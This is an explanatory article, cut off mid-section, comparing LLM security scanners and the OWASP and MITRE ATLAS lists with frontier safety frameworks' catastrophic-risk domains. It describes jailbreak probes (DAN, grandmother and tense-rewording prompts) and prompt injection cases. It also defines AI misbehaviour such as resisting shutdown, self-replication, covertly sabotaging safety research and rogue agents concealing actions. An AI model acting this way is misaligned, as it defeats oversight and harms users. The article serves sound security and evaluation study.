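# What LLM security scanners leave out: OWASP and MITRE ATLAS compared with the catastrophic risks in frontier safety frameworks

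## What LLM scanners and frontier safety frameworks are for

A vulnerability scanner for large language models (LLMs) sends many test prompts or tasks to a model, or to an application that runs on one, and automatically scores the responses. Security teams use scanners to look for weaknesses in a chatbot or an AI agent. The scanner's report often groups these weaknesses by the categories in a public security list, such as the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a community that publishes guidance on software security. The companies that build the most capable models keep their own lists in policies called frontier safety frameworks. These lists cover different risks, including biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

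Comparing the two lists matters when a team has a scan report showing every OWASP category as complete, and a board member or a customer's lawyer asks whether the model behind the team's product is safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The team may be tempted to hand over the report, but whether it answers the question depends on what the scanner did under each category and on what a frontier developer would want to know before calling a model safe in that sense.

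### How a scan runs

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) examines four scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval) and finds the same basic design in each. The scanner sends a target model prompts meant to draw out an invalid response, checks whether the response is invalid, and compiles the failures into a report. An invalid response may contain confidential data or toxic text, and Brokman, Hofman and colleagues concede that the standard can be subjective.

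garak, an open-source scanner that the chip maker NVIDIA backs, makes a convenient worked example because each of its parts has a name. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending out packets and analysing what comes back.

The target of a garak scan can be anything that returns text for an input, such as a bare model, a commercial service, or a dialogue system with filters around it. Two garak reports can therefore describe quite different systems, and a good result for a filtered product may not hold for the model inside it.

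A probe is a test or group of tests for one kind of failure, and it may send thousands of prompts. One garak probe prompts the target to write malware. Another checks whether the target recommends software packages that do not exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and target people who install the package. A third uses "do anything now" (DAN) prompts, which try to get the model to ignore its restrictions. Some tools use a fixed set of prompts, while others use a second language model to write attacks during the test. PyRIT, Microsoft's scanner, can continue a conversation over several turns, using an evaluating model after each reply to determine whether to go on.

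After the target responds, a detector determines whether the probe succeeded. According to the garak documentation, the tool by default takes each probe in turn and runs that probe's detectors on the output. The simplest detectors match strings. In the 2024 description of garak, the DAN detector searches the reply for phrases such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken". It therefore counts a reply that contains such a phrase but nothing harmful as a successful attack, and misses a harmful reply that contains none of the phrases. Other detectors are classifiers (small models trained to recognise, say, toxic text), and some scanners use another LLM to judge the reply.

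Detectors make mistakes fairly often. Brokman and colleagues ran the four scanners against four models with about 5,000 prompts, then labelled more than a thousand responses by hand to check the tools' results. All four tools made notable errors. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in one garak case, while PyRIT's LLM-based judges did best. The study tested versions from the second half of 2024, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of today's tools, but it is a good reason to check which detector produced a given result.

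In the last step, garak writes a log with one record per prompt, a separate "hitlog" of the exchanges in which the target failed, and a summary page for human readers. The summary can group the same results by the OWASP Top 10 or by one of several other schemes. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings give different top-level results and different concentrations of failure, so the choice of scheme affects what a reader sees first. "Complete against OWASP" means, at most, that the tool ran the probes it files under those ten headings. It may have run only a few prompts under some headings, and those prompts may not match the heading's subject closely.

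### What a security taxonomy protects

A security taxonomy is a list of weaknesses or attack techniques that security teams use to name and sort threats to AI systems. Two examples are the OWASP Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. OWASP (2026) presents the current edition of its list as a guide to the most critical security risks facing LLM applications. It addresses the list to developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, who all have a system to defend.

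A vulnerability is defined relative to a system and its defender. Derczynski and colleagues describe a vulnerability in ordinary cybersecurity as a weakness that an adversary can exploit. For language models, they argue that an attack is a departure from the builder's policy, so it can take place only where someone has written down, or otherwise knows, what the application's builder intended. Giving legal advice might be a serious breach for a bank's chatbot but the main purpose of a law firm's, and a scanner can't distinguish the two cases without the policy.

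OWASP's way of ranking risks suits a defender too. Hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the project checked their judgement against thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and that the answer is "putting enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". That is sensible advice for anyone running an application. But the ranking relies partly on past incidents, and a disaster that has never happened has none to count, so only the experts' judgement could put it on the list.

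### What a frontier safety framework decides

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. It helps the developer decide whether a model may be trained further or released. The central thesis of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, was that safety from catastrophic risk needs "science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives its purpose as tracking and preparing for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite of this version was under way.

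OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices meet Californian and European law. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. The framework covers, among other things, a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher bar, using "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Such harms could fall on people with no connection to the application or its owner, and the owner's systems might be unaffected.

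These decisions can come long before there is a product to scan. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes both decisions to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sorts safeguards by three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, the stage in which a customer's scan takes place.

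A framework does not necessarily bind its author to everything in it. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

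The decision is also a judgement rather than a pass rate. OpenAI describes its determinations as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, including automated evaluations, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and outside testing. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A scan report with a percentage on every line looks more precise, but those percentages don't measure whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

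### Terms for severe risks

A *risk domain* is a kind of severe harm that a frontier safety framework or a regulator tracks. Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are one domain in OpenAI's Governance Framework.

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability within a domain at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic places one at AI systems that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI writes its thresholds as tiers, and it has at times treated a model as having reached one only because the company could not rule that out.

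*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. If 10 in 100 novices could finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 in 100 could finish it with the model's help, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. No single response can show uplift, because it is a difference between two conditions. It also depends on the baseline, which is what people can use without the model. For novices, OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons appears to be a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline is likely to make the same model's uplift look smaller.

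*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries, and *propensity* is what it tends to do unprompted. A model that can slip a hidden flaw past an expert code reviewer has a capability. If it does so in ordinary work without being asked, it also has the propensity. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the capability or because it lacks the propensity. Anthropic's policy allows for evidence that models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage, and that they lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage their users.

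This distinction matters most when reading a scan report that includes refusals. If a scanner asks for malware and the target refuses, the scanner records that the attack failed. That result reveals very little about whether the model *could* write the malware, since another prompt might get it. OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt to draw out a model's best performance as a lower bound on its capability, because better techniques may draw out more later.

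*Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example is an agent that evades its operators' attempts to shut it down and keeps working. OpenAI's definition is wider and includes anything a model does autonomously that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

*Autonomous replication* means an AI system copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help. An agent might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a rented server and pay the rent with money it had earned. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed autonomous replication among its research categories, which are areas that could bring severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described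 the worry to general readers as a model that might try to replicate itself or prevent its own shutdown. Either could happen without the other, since a model could copy itself in a sealed laboratory while its operators kept full control, or resist shutdown without leaving its machine.

*AI research sabotage* occurs when an AI system covertly degrades the AI research, especially the safety research, that people ask it to do. A model asked to write safety tests for its successor might write tests that the successor cannot fail. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside the large AI companies, where heavily used models could manipulate both the training of later systems and the evidence about their safety. This requires no outside attacker, since the threat is the model that a security team would normally protect.

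### Four coverage verdicts

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one list to those of another. The comparison between a scan and a framework gives each risk domain one of four coverage verdicts.

| Coverage verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Covered | The scan tests for the harm that the framework tracks, and the results bear on the framework's own question about it. |
| Partly covered | The scan tests some part of that harm, or supplies some of the evidence a framework would need, and leaves the rest unmeasured. |
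| Same word but a different risk | A heading in the scan report shares a term with the risk domain, but the probes under it test for something else. |
| Absent | No probe in the scan addresses the harm. |

A verdict describes what the scan tested, not how safe the model is. A model can still perform terribly on a risk marked "covered", and the danger from a risk marked "absent" is unknown, not low. The third verdict is the easiest to miss, because a reader who searches the report for the right word will find it. Suppose the framework's domain concerned a model manipulating voters, but the probes under "manipulation" tested whether an attacker could manipulate the model. A search for "manipulation" would find those probes, even though the scan hadn't tested the risk to elections.

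## List the security categories: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and a vendor taxonomy

A scan report can take its headings from several security lists. OWASP publishes one list for LLM applications and another for AI agents, MITRE publishes ATLAS, and some security companies, such as Cisco, publish their own. Matching these lists to a frontier safety framework requires knowing what each entry means and which edition it comes from, because OWASP reuses the same codes for different entries in different editions.

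### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. The category descriptions below draw on Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, on SC Media, and on Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an interpretation of the list by a company that sells application-security testing.

| 2026 code | Entry | Meaning | 2025 code |
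|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | An input changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential, regulated or proprietary data through a channel that should not carry it. | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, so a bad output can become a damaging action. | LLM06 |
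| LLM04 | Supply Chain | Someone tampers with a third-party model, dataset or other component before it reaches the application. | LLM03 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data, or the model itself, to change what the model does. | LLM04 |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | The application allows so much computation that the service fails, the bill soars, or an attacker can clone the model. | LLM10 |
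| LLM07 | Misinformation | The model produces a wrong or misleading output that looks credible enough for a person or program to act on. | LLM09 |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | A user extracts system prompts, tool descriptions or other material meant only for the model. | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that feeds documents to the model let an attacker plant false results or learn about other customers' data. | LLM08 |
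| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | The application passes the model's output to a browser, terminal or other program without making it safe first. | LLM05 |

Several of these entries need no attacker. Excessive Agency includes damage from ambiguous or unexpected outputs as well as manipulated ones. For Misinformation, Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that hallucinates a software vulnerability and files a critical ticket, wasting three hours of an engineer's time.

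Each of the ten entries names something that can go wrong for the people who build, run or use an application, and none of them depends on how capable the model is. A small, weak model and the most powerful one on the market can both receive a finding under Prompt Injection, and the finding won't show which of them could help someone plan a cyberattack.

### What changed from the 2025 list

Only LLM01 and LLM02 kept their codes between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so the other eight codes are ambiguous without a year. For example, "LLM06" refers to Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. A report from a tool that still uses the 2025 numbering can therefore be mistaken for one that uses the 2026 numbering.

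The new edition changes the numbering more than the risks themselves. Akamai, another security company, finds that it largely preserves the existing risks. It removes none, and its only new name, Hidden Context Exposure, is for a broader version of System Prompt Leakage. The old entry covered the developer's standing instructions to the model. The new one also covers tool descriptions, policy text that the application retrieves, and anything else in the model's input that the user cannot see.

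Other definitions also grew broader. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that an attacker writes into an agent's long-term memory, which can affect every later session. Data and Model Poisoning now includes the subversion of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Unbounded Consumption now centres on attackers who can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, a problem that reasoning models make worse. Improper Output Handling fell furthest in rank, although it now also covers command-line terminals and programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output links to.

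A tool can update its labels without updating its probes. If its prompt-injection tests all use typed text, they fit the narrower 2025 entry better than the 2026 one, whichever year appears on the tool's report.

### How OWASP ranked the ten

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for about three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for the rest.

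Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on the incident record alone. According to OWASP, security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it rose two places to seventh.

Such a formula puts a harm that has never happened at a disadvantage, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each risk gets one score from 0 to 100 for votes and another for incidents, and the risk in tenth place has 50 for votes and 40 for incidents. Its combined score is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 40 = 47.5. A harm with no incidents gets nothing from the second term, so it needs a vote score of more than 63 to take tenth place.

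Voters overcame that handicap for prompt injection, so who votes probably matters more than the formula. Invicti describes the voters as practitioners who attack and defend LLM systems daily. They deal with leaked data and hijacked agents. Few of them have a professional reason to rank a biological attack highly, since an application's owner can do little about one beyond filtering the model's output.

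The incident evidence is also biased towards frequent events, because a simple count gives a thousand small data leaks more weight than one disaster. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, and a person who gets useful weapons advice from a model may not have exploited any flaw these databases would list. The AI-harm database might include the case, but only after the harm has happened.

OWASP suggests that good defences may explain the low count of prompt injections. Good defences could also explain why there are no records of catastrophic harm, but so could models that can't yet cause it or the fact that nobody has tried, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

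The ranking is still reasonable for its purpose, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as helping readers improve and prioritise their security work. A team with a fixed budget wants to know which ten problems are most likely to hurt it, and giving one of the ten places to engineered pandemics would push out a flaw the team could fix. Leaving such risks out is therefore not a fault, as long as nobody presents the list as an inventory of what AI can do wrong.

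Wilson's advice to control what an AI system can access and do serves the same purpose. Such controls protect the application and whatever it connects to. They do much less to stop a user from acting on a dangerous answer elsewhere, because nothing in the application has broken.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published a separate list for AI agents on 10 December 2025 and reported input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers (OWASP, 2025). The LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. According to the 2026 LLM list, neither list is enough alone, so scanning an agent against only the LLM list omits part of OWASP's guidance.

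The last column lists the incidents that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cited to introduce the entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. "ASI" stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list.

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect an agent, for example to send out private data. | EchoLeak |
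| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope. | None given |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while it runs. | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | A plain-language request leads the agent to run an attacker's code. | AutoGPT |
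| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False entries in an agent's memory change its behaviour long afterwards. | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Fake messages between agents misdirect a whole group of them. | None given |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage at each step. | None given |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident explanations persuade a human operator to approve a harmful action. | None given |
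| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent acts on its own direction, against its owner's aims, and may conceal it. | Replit |

EchoLeak, the first of these incidents, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker inject instructions without the victim clicking on anything.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the entries "are not theoretical risks", and they designed the list to respond to failures that early users of agents had already met. That makes the list credible to a security team, but it also means that the selection favours harms with precedents, much as the incident data does in the LLM ranking. However, the announcement names an incident for only six of the ten entries.

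Most of the entries describe someone or something turning an agent against its owner. ASI10 is the clearest exception, because the problem starts with the agent itself. It is the OWASP entry closest to what frontier developers mean by loss of control, though how close depends on which tests are run under that label.

### How MITRE ATLAS is built

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE based it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. ATLAS is an unranked matrix, with the attacker's goals, called tactics, across the top and the methods for reaching each goal, called techniques, underneath. Some techniques have sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists defences, called mitigations, and case studies that each break one attack into the techniques it used.

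CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* opens with a case from 2020. Microsoft's red team targeted an internal model that automatically granted requests for cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly. Those inputs made the real model approve requests it should have refused. Sending the queries falls under the ATLAS tactic AI Model Access, and building the copy falls under AI Attack Staging, where an attacker prepares an attack on a model. MITRE took the other fourteen tactics from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network towards an AI system behaves like any other intruder.

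| Tactic | What the adversary is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target AI system |
| Resource Development | Build or acquire tools, data and infrastructure |
| Initial Access | Get a foothold in the system or its supply chain |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model, whether by sending queries or by obtaining its weights |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold, for example through poisoned data |
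| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection and get past safeguards |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and secrets |
| Discovery | Map the AI environment from inside |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the network towards the AI system |
| Collection | Gather data and model files |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the model |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
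| Exfiltration | Steal the model or its data |
| Impact | Manipulate, degrade or destroy the AI system, or use it for harm |

Every row describes an adversary's goal, and every technique beneath it is defined as a way for an adversary to reach one of these goals. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) defines the whole catalogue in terms of adversaries who target AI-enabled systems.

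ATLAS partly covers misuse of a model. Its Impact tactic includes using an AI system for harm, and *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed LLM servers, describes ATLAS as covering attacks "with and against AI". An ATLAS report could therefore include a criminal getting a company's chatbot to write malware. But the matrix has no obvious place for a model that, without being attacked, resists its operators or secretly sabotages the research they give it.

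MITRE dealt with a similar case in February 2026, when it analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and identified the techniques that adversaries rely on most. The team treated the agent's autonomy as a new route for attackers.

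Nothing in the matrix requires the adversary to be human. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, an analyst could describe the break-in with tactics such as Credential Access and Lateral Movement. But that description would not measure the agent's propensity to attempt a break-in, which a developer needs to know beforehand.

Since September 2025 each technique has also carried a maturity level, which records how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

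- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized* means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The lowest level leaves more room in ATLAS than in OWASP's incident data for attacks that have not yet happened outside a laboratory. ATLAS wouldn't exclude a catastrophic risk just because it is rare, but it would exclude some because they don't involve an adversary. The levels also don't measure severity, so a Feasible technique could in principle do far more damage than a Realized one.

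### Versions of ATLAS

ATLAS grows quickly, so a claim to cover some share of it means little without a version number. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 30 techniques. The November 2025 figures below come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The May 2026 tactic and technique counts come from MITRE's (2026) data file, and the other May figures come from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
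|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| v5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| v5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | not given | not given |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |

Published totals can differ even for the same release. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, says ATLAS has 170 techniques, which matches the May total when sub-techniques are included.

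Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. In version 5.0.0, MITRE added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and stealing data through its tools. A collaboration between MITRE and companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase contributed more than 45 further techniques and sub-techniques in its latest phase, which ended with the April 2026 update. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so the May counts may already be out of date.

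A scanner with probes for 50 techniques that appear in both releases would cover 76% of version 5.0.0 and just under 50% of the May 2026 release, even though the tool hadn't changed. In June 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cited the November 2025 count of 84 techniques.

### Cisco's attempt at a wider list

Leung and colleagues studied which AI losses insurers cover. They started from the OWASP and MITRE catalogues, found them insufficient, and added other threats for a total of 55. The additions include two threats that don't require an attacker. One is model drift, in which a model gets worse without anyone noticing because the world no longer resembles its training data. The other is the failure of a widely used model, which causes losses at many companies at once.

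In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that ATLAS and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem. To give security teams broader coverage, they offer a single taxonomy for attacks on AI systems and for harmful content. Its two main parts work quite differently.

The part about attacks resembles ATLAS and has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The report does not try to count the procedures below these, which are the exact steps and tools of particular attacks. For example, the objective Goal Hijacking (OB-001) includes the technique Direct Prompt Injection (AITech-1.1), in which a user's prompt overrides the system's instructions. In a subtechnique under another objective, an attacker registers a malicious tool with the same name as a legitimate database tool, so that agents call the wrong one. Separate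 lists cover 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, and 22 threats to the supply chain.

Chang and colleagues define all 19 objectives as an attacker's goals, so this part assumes an adversary, as ATLAS does. One objective is called "Sabotage/Integrity Loss", and by that definition the sabotage is an attacker's goal.

The taxonomy lists each technique under one objective, although many serve several. For example, it lists Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise, but Chang and colleagues note that this technique supports nearly every other objective. A report that groups results by objective could therefore show activity under Supply Chain Compromise when the tool has only tested whether an attack can avoid detection.

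The part about content drops the attacker. It classifies harmful outputs, which Chang and colleagues say do not necessarily result from an attack, into 25 categories:

| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Hacking | 2 | Malware and exploits; cyber abuse |
| Safety Harms and Toxicity | 16 | Hate speech; self-harm; scams; disinformation |
| Integrity Compromise | 4 | Hallucinations; unauthorised medical advice |
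| Intellectual Property Compromise | 2 | Copyrighted works; confidential business material |
| Privacy Attacks | 1 | Personal, health or payment data |

One of the sixteen safety harms covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which do not appear in any heading of the OWASP lists. The same group includes profanity. This part of the taxonomy classifies outputs that a filter might block, and a category can include both a crude insult and a serious threat to life without distinguishing them by scale.

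Cisco recommends testing the two parts together by checking whether different jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) can make the model produce each type of harmful content. Even ten jailbreaks would make 250 combinations, so a tool that claims to follow the taxonomy could easily have tested only a fraction of them.

Chang and colleagues also grade the other lists. Their table includes these ratings:

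| Dimension | ATLAS | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole lifecycle of a system | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Yes |
| Images, audio and other media | No | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | No | Yes |

Cisco sells AI security products and gave its own framework full marks, and a couple of its ratings for rival frameworks look harsh. ATLAS gets a "No" for agents and tools, though MITRE had added agent techniques in version 5.0.0 three months earlier. OWASP gets a "No" for content safety, though its 2025 list already had an entry for Misinformation, which Cisco counts as a content harm. OWASP's "No" for other media is now out of date, because the 2026 edition of its Prompt Injection entry includes images, audio and video.

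The choice of rows matters more for catastrophic risk than the ratings do. None of the seven rows covers how capable a model is, how much it would help someone cause mass harm, or whether its operators could still stop it, so a taxonomy can be rated "Yes" on every row without addressing these questions.

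## Check what scanners test under each category

The headings in a scan report come from labels someone assigned to the tests. A label may follow an old edition of a list such as OWASP's, and the test under it may be a single prompt. Readers have to check the prompts and the detector behind a heading to find out what it covers.

### How a garak probe gets its label

Each garak probe is a short piece of code, and one line of that code lists its labels, called tags. The garak reference documentation shows this line for the probe malwaregen.TopLevel. One of the probe's two prompt templates asks for a virus in a given programming language, and the other asks for code to take control of a computer. Its tags come from five labelling schemes, including AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which sorts failures into security, ethics and performance. OWASP is not among the five, so a report grouped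 by the OWASP Top 10 has no heading for this probe.

NVIDIA also offers garak's probes through a service called NeMo Auditor. In spring 2026, NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* listed 178 probes in 35 families, along with each probe's tags. The table counts the probes under each OWASP tag. Its last column gives the entry with the same code in OWASP's 2026 list.

| Tag | Probes | What most of them try to do | 2026 entry with this code |
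|---|---|---|---|
| llm01 | 80 | Override instructions with jailbreaks, encoded text or hidden commands | Prompt Injection |
| llm02 | 24 | Produce output that could harm a browser, database or terminal, or code that imports invented packages | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| llm03 | 0 | | Excessive Agency |
| llm04 | 1 | Destabilise the model by repeating a token many times | Supply Chain |
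| llm05 | 8 | Produce terminal codes, or confuse the model with unusual tokens | Data and Model Poisoning |
| llm06 | 32 | Extract training text, product keys or private data | Unbounded Consumption |
| llm07 | 0 | | Misinformation |
| llm08 | 0 | | Hidden Context Exposure |
| llm09 | 16 | Draw out false claims or invented packages | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| llm10 | 21 | Extract training text, or lead the model off topic | Improper Output Handling |

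Only the first row matches the 2026 list. The tags appear to follow OWASP's original 2023 numbering, in which LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure and LLM10 was Model Theft. Half of the 32 probes tagged llm06 check whether the model can recite newspaper articles or passages from books, including Harry Potter. Someone who read the codes by the 2025 list would mistake a good result for llm06 for evidence about Excessive Agency.

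Excessive Agency was LLM08 in the 2023 list, and no garak probe has that tag. This is understandable because a tool that only sends prompts and reads replies can't inspect most of the permissions an application gives its model. Even a garak report with a result for every tag in use leaves three of the ten original categories untested.

### How much testing stands behind a heading

A single probe is enough to produce a result under llm04. Eight probes have the llm05 tag, but NVIDIA's default configuration runs only two of them, and both check whether the model will print control codes that could interfere with a terminal. Those two probes are also tagged llm01 and llm02, so one narrow behaviour counts under three headings. Similarly, llm06 and llm10 share 18 probes, so a model that recites a novel will appear to have two separate problems.

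The size of the whole scan can hide this, because the total doesn't show how many prompts went to any one category. NVIDIA's default configuration makes about 79,070 requests, which is roughly 26,000 prompts with three replies each. In Brokman and colleagues' 2024 comparison of four scanners, 2,852 of garak's 3,947 prompts (72%) belonged to a single group, which mostly tested for bias about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion.

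Some probes contain only a few prompts. *AI Subprompts Categories for Scans*, published by the security company AccuKnox, lists prompt counts for one family of garak probes. The bullying probe has seven prompts, the one for sexualising people has three, and the one for slurs has one. Another probe uses six prompts to check whether the model talks as if it were a person. Its detector searches the reply for words such as "I" and "my", so almost any first-person answer counts as a failure.

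Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have a similar weakness. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to see which concepts ten benchmarks tested. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, and covered most of the others thinly. A few heavily tested concepts, such as English football, dominated the averages. The study didn't include scanners, but a scanner's overall pass rate is also an average, and it mostly reflects the most common types of prompt in the tool.

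### Tests that the taxonomy has no place for

Of garak's 178 probes, 38 have no OWASP tag, including all four malware probes, a probe called MaliciousUses, and one that requests instructions for making harmful substances by appealing to the memory of the user's grandmother. These are among the closest probes to the misuse that frontier safety frameworks address.

The missing tags affect which tests run as well as how the report looks. NVIDIA lets users filter a scan by tag, and if a configuration names both probes and a tag, only the named probes with that tag run. A team that filters by "owasp" to produce an OWASP report therefore skips the malware tests. MaliciousUses probably would not have run anyway, because the default configuration omits it and NVIDIA puts it in the lowest of four tiers of importance.

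Such probes don't fit naturally into OWASP's lists, because a chatbot can write malware on request even when nothing in the application is broken. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* similarly concentrates on security, though it acknowledges that red-teaming can extend further.

garak does have a scheme of its own with room for the malware probes. It files them under a heading called LegalGoodsServices, together with two probes that beg the model for Windows product keys. The heading makes sense for a company worried about illegal content. It is not much help to a reader who wants to know about cyberattacks.

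A test can also have an OWASP category whose name doesn't show what the test covers. One family of probes rewrites dangerous requests in the past or future tense, and NVIDIA's description mentions prompts about creating weapons. All four probes are tagged llm01 because changing the tense is a way to get around the model's restrictions. If the model answered a weapons prompt, an OWASP report would list the failure as Prompt Injection.

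New tags can make such tests visible again. Version 0.17.0 of garak, released in September 2026, added tags that group results by risk categories from the EU AI Act, according to *Garak Assess*, a review of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. The malware probes now have the tag "offensive:exploitation", which is closer to the language of catastrophic risk. But a tag only changes where a result appears in the report, and TopLevel still has just two prompt templates.

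### Labels and tests in other scanners

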